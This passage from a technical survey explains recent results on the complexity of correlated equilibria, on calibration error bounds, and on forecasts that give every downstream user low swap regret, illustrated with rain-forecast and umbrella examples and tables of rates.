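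Anagnostides and colleagues call a finite set S with this property a fixed set. For example, f(x) = 1 − x on the interval from 0 to 1 has only one fixed point, 0.5, but {0.2, 0.8} is a fixed set because f swaps its two points. An ε-correlated equilibrium of the imitation game gives a fixed set with an average error of at most 2√ε. So if fixed sets are hard to find, correlated equilibria are too.

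### The scaling argument

The proof shows how to recover a fixed point from a fixed set. The simplest case is a cycle, in which f sends each of k points to the next and the last back to the first. Replace f by

f_α(x) = (1 − α)x + αf(x)

which has the same fixed points but moves x only a fraction α of the way to f(x). All the points of a cycle of f_α lie within about kα of each other. If f is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that it stretches distances by at most a factor L, the movements f(x) − x are nearly equal at all these points. But the movements along a cycle add up to zero, so each must itself be nearly zero, with length at most (L + 1)kα. With L = 1 and α = 0.0005, every point of a cycle of at most 10 points is within 0.01 of being fixed.

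In a general fixed set, each point is an average of several images, so one small α is not enough. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore use a function that applies f_α to r copies of the cube, with a different α for each. A fixed set of this function gives a fixed set of f_α for each of these α, all with the same matrix P of averaging weights.

The next step is a random walk on the k points, with P as its transition matrix. At scale α, a walk much shorter than 1/α stays in a small region. A walk much longer than 1/α has an average movement f(x) − x close to zero, because its total displacement cannot exceed the size of the cube. The proof needs both properties at once. As the walk gets longer, the entropy of its endpoint, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, never decreases and never exceeds log k. So among r scales, there is at least one where the long walk's entropy exceeds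 the short walk's by at most (log k)/r. At that scale, the long walk ends in nearly the same places as the short one, so its endpoints are close together and their movements are nearly equal. Since these movements average to nearly zero, some point is nearly fixed.

The number of scales need only grow logarithmically with the number of points allowed. The smallest α is then a fixed power of 1/k, and ε must be small enough to detect errors at that scale.

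### What the support bound means

The argument depends on the limit on the support, the number of strategy pairs. Without it, one can easily find an approximate fixed set by starting anywhere, applying f about 1/ε times and taking all the points visited. The hardness result concerns values of ε so small that this method would visit more than d^C points.

The theorem therefore rules out algorithms whose running time is polynomial in d and log(1/ε), unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. Linear programming achieves such a running time when the game lists its actions. The theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm whose running time is a power of 1/ε, because its output could use more than d^C pairs. The hardness also applies to a program that samples from an equilibrium without listing its support, if ε is a small enough power of 1/K, where K is the size of the support.

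Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a lower bound that does not depend on PPAD. An algorithm that can only look up the players' losses at points it chooses needs a number of queries exponential in d/log d, for the same ε and support limit.

The same hardness holds for games with linear losses on polytopes, a class that includes extensive-form games, when ε is exponentially small. For ε = 1/poly, the proof relies on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, under which certain circuit problems in PPAD stay hard even if a solution may violate a constant fraction of the constraints. OpenAI announced a proof in 2026, according to *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), but Anagnostides and colleagues still state this part of their result as conditional on the conjecture. The hard polytope games are not extensive-form games, so this result does not settle the complexity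 of games such as poker.

Restricting the replacements makes the problem much easier. In *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm for games with convex losses and a fixed number of players that handles all replacements depending on polynomially many features, in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. If the losses are also quadratic, the running time depends on a power of log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε. For these games, finding such a Φ-equilibrium is therefore easy, while finding a correlated equilibrium with limited support is PPAD-hard.

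### Extensive-form games

In November 2026, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, proved that finding an exact correlated equilibrium of an extensive-form game is no harder than the other problems in PPAD. The game may have any number of players, but they must never forget their own past moves or what they knew. The algorithm works as follows:

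1. Find a very accurate approximate Nash equilibrium, a problem already known to be in PPAD. Independent play of this kind is also an approximate correlated equilibrium.
2. Choose a small set of joint strategies and new probabilities for them that leave every player's gain from every deviation unchanged. A game with L endings needs at most 1 + L(L − 1) joint strategies, which is 9,901 for 100 endings.
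3. Solve a linear programme for exact equilibrium probabilities on this set. A solution exists because the approximate equilibrium is so accurate that, with the numbers in the game's description, the constraints could not be so nearly satisfiable without being exactly satisfiable.

Cheval and colleagues also proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for two players if the equilibrium may use at most (d₁ + 1)(d₂ + 1) joint strategies, where d₁ and d₂ are the dimensions of the players' strategy sets. Their proof covers this bound and a closely related one, but not every polynomial bound, so a polynomial-time algorithm that finds equilibria with larger support remains possible. Finding a good equilibrium is harder than finding any equilibrium. Deciding whether some correlated equilibrium has total payoff above a given threshold is EXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it.

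Finite-horizon Markov games have exponentially many strategies, but there is an efficient algorithm for them when the number of players is fixed. In these games, the players move simultaneously at each stage, and their moves and chance determine the next state. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) gives the algorithm, which runs in time polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the game. It works backwards from the last stage and, at each stage, finds a correlated equilibrium in which a player's expected payoff from obeying is the same for every recommendation. Players receive their whole plans at the start, so without this property they could infer from a recommendation for a later stage whether that stage was worth reaching. The problem becomes PPAD-hard when the number of players is large, or when there are two players and ε is exponentially small.

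## Calibration again: forecasts that give every user low swap regret, 2021–2026

Foster and Vohra's calibrated forecasts gave low swap regret to the player who made them. A public forecast can do the same for many users at once. For example, a weather service might announce a chance of rain each morning, and each user then takes the action with the smallest expected loss if the forecast is right. The forecaster knows neither the users' available actions nor their losses. Each user could run Blum and Mansour's algorithm, but Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, point out that this takes some sophistication and a separate run for every user.

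### When no user has any regret

Forecasts are perfectly calibrated exactly when every such user has zero swap regret.

Foster and Vohra argued one direction in the 1990s. If the forecasts are calibrated, each action's average loss on the days with forecast p equals the expected loss the user calculated from p. The user chose the action with the lowest expected loss, so no other action would have done better on those days.

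For the other direction, suppose that it rained on a fraction ρ of the n days with forecast p, where ρ ≠ p. A user who has to name a probability, and whose loss is the squared error, repeats the forecast and so has a swap regret of at least n(ρ − p)², as in the earlier calculation.

The argument also works when forecasts are slightly miscalibrated. If losses lie between 0 and 1, an action's average loss differs from what the user calculated by at most |ρ − p|, so switching to another action reduces the loss by at most 2|ρ − p| per day. Every user's swap regret is therefore at most twice the total calibration error.

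Miscalibrated forecasts may cause no swap regret for users with few actions. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) considers a forecaster who says 25% on half the days, all of them dry, and 75% on the other half, all of them wet. A user who only chooses whether to carry an umbrella has no swap regret, whatever chance of rain they require before carrying one. If that threshold lies between 25% and 75%, the user is right every day. Otherwise the user does the same thing every day, and doing the opposite every day would have been worse.

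Suppose a user can also wear a raincoat, which loses 0.1 on a dry day and 0.5 on a wet one, while the wrong choice about the umbrella loses 1 and the right one loses 0. When the forecast is a 25% chance of rain, the expected loss is 0.2 with the raincoat and 0.25 with neither, so the user wears the raincoat. This happens on half of the days, all of them dry, and going without would have saved 0.1 each time.

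### Calibration error since 2021

Foster and Vohra's upper bound of order T^(2/3) on total calibration error was the best known for more than two decades. The only general lower bound was √T, which any forecaster incurs on fair coin flips. Qiao and Valiant (2020) raised it to T^0.528 in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*.

Their proof uses the fact that forecasters can repair some of their past errors. Suppose it rained on 40 of the 100 days with a forecast of 30%. If the chance of rain on a later day is 25%, the forecaster can say 30% again, which on average brings the record closer to 30%. This repair works only when the true chance is below 30%. If it had rained on too few of the 100 days, the true chance would have to be above 30%. An adversary therefore tries to choose chances of rain for which the forecaster cannot repair old errors.

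Qiao and Valiant turned this into a game on a row of n cells, which stand for small ranges of probability. A plus in a cell stands for too much rain and a minus for too little. In each round:

1. The pointer, who plays the adversary's part, picks an empty cell.
2. The labeler, who plays the forecaster's part, removes minuses to the left of that cell and pluses to its right.
3. The labeler puts a plus or a minus in the cell.

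The pointer tries to preserve as many signs as possible. A simple strategy is to start in the middle, move right after a plus and left after a minus, and halve the remaining range each time. No later pick can remove an earlier sign, so ten signs survive on a row of 1,023 cells. More elaborate strategies preserve a number of signs that grows as a fixed power of n, which gives the lower bound on calibration error.

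In this game the pointer may pick each cell only once. In *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) let the pointer reuse cells that the labeler has emptied, and proved that the new game also yields upper bounds on calibration error. If the labeler can limit the number of surviving signs to order n^(1−c) after n rounds, some forecaster has a total calibration error of order T^(2/3 − c/18). They found a labeler that does this for some constant c > 0, but did not give the value of c.

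Their labeler splits the row into halves, splits each half again, and so on. A pick in the right half removes every minus in the left half. Once many minuses have been removed this way, the labeler can place more minuses and fewer pluses from then on. If it played the halves as separate games instead, every pick might leave a lasting sign. Each time the row doubles in length, the share of picks that can leave lasting signs falls by a constant factor, and these factors multiply to a power of n.

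Dagan and colleagues also raised the lower bound to T^0.54389, using an oblivious adversary, whereas Qiao and Valiant's adversary had to react to the forecasts. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson simplified the labeler's strategy and obtained the first explicit exponent below 2/3 (*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*). The table leaves out constant factors.

| Result | Total calibration error | For a million days |
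|---|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra | at most T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Dai and Fishelson | at most T^0.66294 | 9,500 |
| Dagan and colleagues | at least T^0.54389 | 1,830 |
| Qiao and Valiant | at least T^0.528 | 1,470 |
| Coin flips | at least √T | 1,000 |

The new upper bound is thus only about 5% lower for a million days, and the gap between the exponents is still 0.12. The proofs by Dagan and colleagues and by Dai and Fishelson show only that a good forecaster exists, because they use the minimax theorem to let the forecaster know each day's chance of rain in advance. In *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, Zhang (2026) replaced these known chances with estimates and corrected for their errors using a method based on Blackwell's theorem. The algorithm runs in polynomial time but takes T^(7/2) log T operations, or about 10²² for a million days.

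### Calibration Decision Loss

Calibration error has a lower bound of T^0.54389, so no forecaster can guarantee users √T regret by bounding calibration error alone. But users' swap regret can be much smaller than the calibration error. Hu and Wu give the example of a forecaster who says 40% when the true frequency of rain is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. The forecasts are off by 20 points every day, yet a user who carries an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% loses nothing, because each forecast is on the same side of 50% as the true frequency.

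More generally, an error matters to this user only if the forecast and the true frequency lie on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose the forecaster uses 10,000 evenly spaced forecasts for 10,000 days each, and every forecast is off by one percentage point. The total calibration error over these 100 million days is a million. Only the 200 or so forecasts within one point of 50% can lead the user to the wrong choice. Even if all of them do, the user's regret is only about 20,000, which is 2√T.

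Hu and Wu define the Calibration Decision Loss as the largest swap regret of any user who best-responds to the forecasts and whose losses lie between 0 and 1. They divide it by T, but the rates below are totals. It is zero only for perfectly calibrated forecasts. If the average calibration error per round is e, the average Calibration Decision Loss lies between e² and 2e. Hu and Wu also show how to compute it from a record of forecasts by solving a linear programme.

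Their forecaster keeps the total Calibration Decision Loss at order √T log T, which is optimal up to the logarithm. It uses a grid of about √T forecasts and ensures that a forecast made on n days is off by at most about 1/√n. For a user with two actions and a threshold, the argument runs as follows:

1. A forecast at distance δ from the threshold can mislead the user only if its error is at least δ, so only if n is at most about 1/δ².
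2. It then adds at most about n × 1/√n = √n to the regret, which is at most 1/δ.
3. The grid points lie at distances of about 1/√T, 2/√T, 3/√T and so on from the threshold. Their contributions add up to at most √T (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is of order √T log T.

Any other user's problem is a weighted combination of such threshold problems. Checking the threshold problems alone therefore gives the right answer to within a factor of 2, provided regret is calculated by letting the user change their action separately for each forecast. Calculating regret this way detects the error in the example with the 25% and 75% forecasts, even with two actions.

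The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions, although swap regret for N arbitrary actions must grow with N. The adversary here controls only whether it rains, so each user faces only two possible loss vectors.

Other measures change only slightly when the forecasts change slightly. The distance to calibration, for example, is the smallest average change that would make the forecasts calibrated. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) shows that forecasts with a small distance can still serve users badly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of the days, all dry, and 49.99% on the other half, all wet. Changing every forecast to 50% makes them calibrated, so the distance is only 0.0001, but the umbrella user is wrong every day.

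Adding random noise to forecasts at distance ε from calibration can reduce both the calibration error and the Calibration Decision Loss to about √ε per round, and Hartline and colleagues prove that no such post-processing does better in general. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) lists a lower bound of T^(1/3) and an upper bound of √T for the smooth calibration error, which is closely related to distance from calibration. Even a forecaster that matched the lower bound would have ε of order T^(−2/3), so the best total swap regret that post-processing could guarantee users would be of order T^(2/3).

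### Forecasts that are unbiased on chosen rounds

Roth and Shi achieved swap regret of order √T for rain forecasts slightly earlier, though their bound has an extra factor of N for a user with N actions. Their method requires a weaker condition than calibration and extends to forecasts of several quantities.

The bias for action a is the difference between the sum of the forecasts and the sum of the outcomes over the rounds in which a user played a. In each of these rounds, the user played a because its expected loss under the forecast was smaller than that of any other action b. Losses are linear in the outcome, so the total losses of a and b on these rounds each differ from the predicted totals by at most L times the bias, where L limits how quickly a loss changes with the outcome. Replacing a with b therefore reduces the total loss by at most 2L times the bias. The user's swap regret is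 at most 2L times the sum of the biases for all N actions.

A forecaster that knows the users needs to control the bias only on these sets of rounds. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies a forecaster with its own interests, such as a power company that uses forecasts of grid stress to encourage people to save energy. The forecaster uses past data to pick the forecasting rule that serves it best among those with little bias on every set. Users still have low swap regret if they trust the forecasts. But as with calibration, always announcing the average outcome also meets the low-bias condition.

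A forecaster who doesn't know the users can prepare for every possible one. The forecasts that lead a user to play a given action form a convex set, which is an interval when the forecast is a single probability. A grid of √T forecasts has only about T/2 intervals. A 2023 algorithm by Noarov and co-authors keeps the bias small on every set in a list, with a bound that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the list's length. Roth and Shi apply it to all the intervals, which covers every possible user.

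When there are two quantities to forecast, such as the travel times on two roads, the sets are convex polygons. On an m by m grid, the logarithm of the number of polygons is of order m^(2/3). Roth and Shi balance the resulting bias against the rounding error by choosing m = T^(3/8), and obtain swap regret of order N T^(5/8). Their algorithm takes exponential time because it must list all the polygons.

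In June 2026, Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues replaced the polygons with triangles in *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret*. A user with N actions divides the square of possible forecasts into at most N polygons, which can be cut into on the order of N triangles in total. The grid has polynomially many triangles, so the algorithm is efficient. The next table omits constants, logarithms and the factor L, and d is the number of quantities.

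| Quantities forecast | Roth and Shi | Rivkin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N√T | |
| 2 | N T^(5/8) | √(NT) |
| Any fixed d | | N^(⌈d/2⌉/2) √T |
| Any d, with N known to the forecaster | T^(2/3), for users who respond smoothly | d√(NT) |

For a user with ten actions, two quantities and a million rounds, the bound falls from about 56,000 to 3,200.

In high dimensions there are too many pieces to handle separately, so Rivkin and colleagues control the total bias over all of a user's actions. They list every way a user with N actions could divide the grid of forecasts. There are about T^(Nd²) ways, and the logarithm of this number gives the factor d√N in the bound. The list is far too long for the algorithm to be practical.

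Roth and Shi had instead used a limited list of approximate loss functions, but a small difference between loss functions can change a user's regret a lot. In the example with forecasts of 49.99% and 50.01%, a user who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 49.98% always carries it and has no regret, while the user with a threshold of 50% is always wrong. Their bound for high dimensions therefore assumes that users switch gradually between actions as the forecast changes.

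When there is more than one quantity, the dependence on N is probably unavoidable. Rivkin and colleagues construct a user with on the order of T actions whose average swap regret is at least about the square of the average calibration error. A swap regret bound below T^(1−a), for some fixed a > 0, that did not depend on N would therefore imply a major advance in calibration for many quantities, where Foster and Vohra's rate is T^((d+1)/(d+2)). When the number of possible outcomes is large, *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) shows that reaching an average calibration error of ε can take a number of rounds exponential in a power of 1/ε. If fewer rounds were always enough, a learner in a large game could forecast its own losses, best-respond, and beat the 2024 lower bound for extensive-form games.

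### Swap regret over a continuous set of actions

A user whose action is to report a probability has infinitely many actions. *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* studies a learner who picks a point in a d-dimensional convex set and whose regret is measured against swap functions that can send each point to any other point in the set. This regret is called full swap regret, to distinguish it from linear swap regret.

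The simplest method runs Blum and Mansour's reduction on a grid, with one copy of a learning algorithm for each grid point. On an interval with m grid points, rounding adds up to T/m to the regret if the losses have bounded slope. If the losses are also smooth, meaning that their slope changes at a bounded rate, the learner can reduce this to T/m² by randomising between the two nearest grid points. The copies' regrets add up to about √(mT) in general. If the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola, each copy's regret is only of order log T and the total is about m. Choosing the best m gives the last column of the table, which omits logarithms.

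| Losses with bounded slope | d dimensions | Interval (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No further assumption | T^((d+1)/(d+2)) | T^(2/3) |
| Smooth | T^((d+2)/(d+4)) | T^(3/5) |
| Linear or concave | T^((d+1)/(d+3)) | √T |
| Strongly convex | T^(d/(d+1)) | √T |
| Strongly convex and smooth | T^(d/(d+2)) | T^(1/3) |

Squared error is strongly convex and smooth, so the last row includes the T^(1/3) bound on squared calibration error derived earlier. The paper also treats forecasters who can announce only multiples of some step g, such as 5%, and compete only with others under the same rule. Their squared calibration error is of order √(gT) or T^(1/3), whichever is larger. For a million rounds and steps of 5%, this is about 220, compared with about 4,500 for the standard reduction with 20 or so actions.

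The linear row also covers games in which the learner has many actions but the losses vary in only a few dimensions. If a learner has a million actions and its opponent has three, the learner's losses are linear in a three-dimensional vector describing the opponent's play. The learner's average swap regret falls to ε in about 1/ε³ rounds, up to constants and logarithms, however many actions it has.

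The table shows an odd gap for intervals. Linear and strongly convex losses both allow √T, but for other convex losses the only bound was the general T^(2/3). For external regret, convex losses are no harder than linear ones, because after playing x_t the learner can replace the loss function with its tangent line at x_t. The tangent equals the loss at x_t and lies on or below it everywhere else, so the learner's regret on the tangents is at least its true regret.

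This fails for swap regret because a learner has to randomise to keep swap regret low, and the tangent depends on the point it draws. If the loss is |x − 0.5| and the learner chooses between 0.2 and 0.8 at random, the tangent slopes down in one case and up in the other, so no single linear loss represents the round. With linear losses the learner can also randomise between the two ends of the interval, but here the loss is 0.5 at both ends and 0 in the middle.

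In February 2026, *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* closed the gap with an algorithm whose swap regret is of order √T log T. Every convex loss with bounded slope is, up to a constant, an average of V-shaped losses |x − v|, so the analysis can concentrate on these. As in the calibration proofs, it first lets the learner know the distribution of the next loss. The difficulty is that no fixed grid works:

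- If the loss is always |x − v| and v lies midway between two grid points, the learner loses half the spacing every round. To keep this near √T over a million rounds, it needs about 500 points.
- For each grid point b in the lower half, the adversary can mix |x − b| and |x − (b + 1/2)| almost equally, with a tiny preference for b. The learner plays b, but by luck b + 1/2 often turns out better. Over m grid points this adds up to about √(mT), or 22,000 for 500 points.

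In the second case a coarse grid would be better. The expected loss is almost flat between b and b + 1/2, so the learner could play 1/2 for every b with almost no extra loss. The algorithm therefore keeps grids of several widths and in each round picks one based on how widely the minimum of the next loss may vary. A further step removes the need to know the distribution and keeps the running time polynomial.

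The result also gives the first near-√T guarantee for calibrated forecasts of a median. Suppose a courier announces a median delivery time each day. The announcements are calibrated if, across the days when the courier says 40 minutes, half of the deliveries take less and half take more, and likewise for every other announced time. The matching loss is absolute error, which is convex but not strongly convex.

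### Estimating the error from a sample

Users may want to check a forecaster's record before trusting its forecasts. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, call a calibration measure actionable if it limits the swap regret of every user, and testable if a finite sample gives a good estimate of it. Calibration Decision Loss is actionable but not testable.

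Suppose a forecaster draws p uniformly between 1/3 and 2/3 each day and it then rains with probability exactly p. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but in any finite sample they are all different, so a swap function can replace each one with 1 if it rained that day and 0 if it did not. For a user who reports a probability and loses the squared error, this lowers the loss by at least 1/9 per day, however long the sample. Any measure that bounds the swap regret of users who best respond exactly to the forecasts must therefore be at least 1/9 on the sample. Such a measure is not testable, because a testable measure would have to approach zero here as the sample grows.

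One remedy is to restrict the swap functions, for example to those that never reverse the order of two forecasts. This makes the measure testable, but users lose the guarantee against other swaps. Bairaktari and colleagues prefer to change how users respond. If users round each forecast to one of m values before choosing an action, many days share the same rounded forecast, so the true frequency on those days can be estimated from the sample. With m of order T^(1/3), the resulting measure has an estimation error of order T^(−1/3), by the same trade-off between rounding error and sampling error as in Foster and Vohra's grid.

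Their own measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, can be tested at close to the best possible rate. It limits regret against all swap functions, but only for users who respond in the prescribed way, roughly by treating the forecast as accurate only to a suitable precision. Users can round forecasts this way without knowing anything about the forecaster, but those who play exact best responses get no such guarantee.
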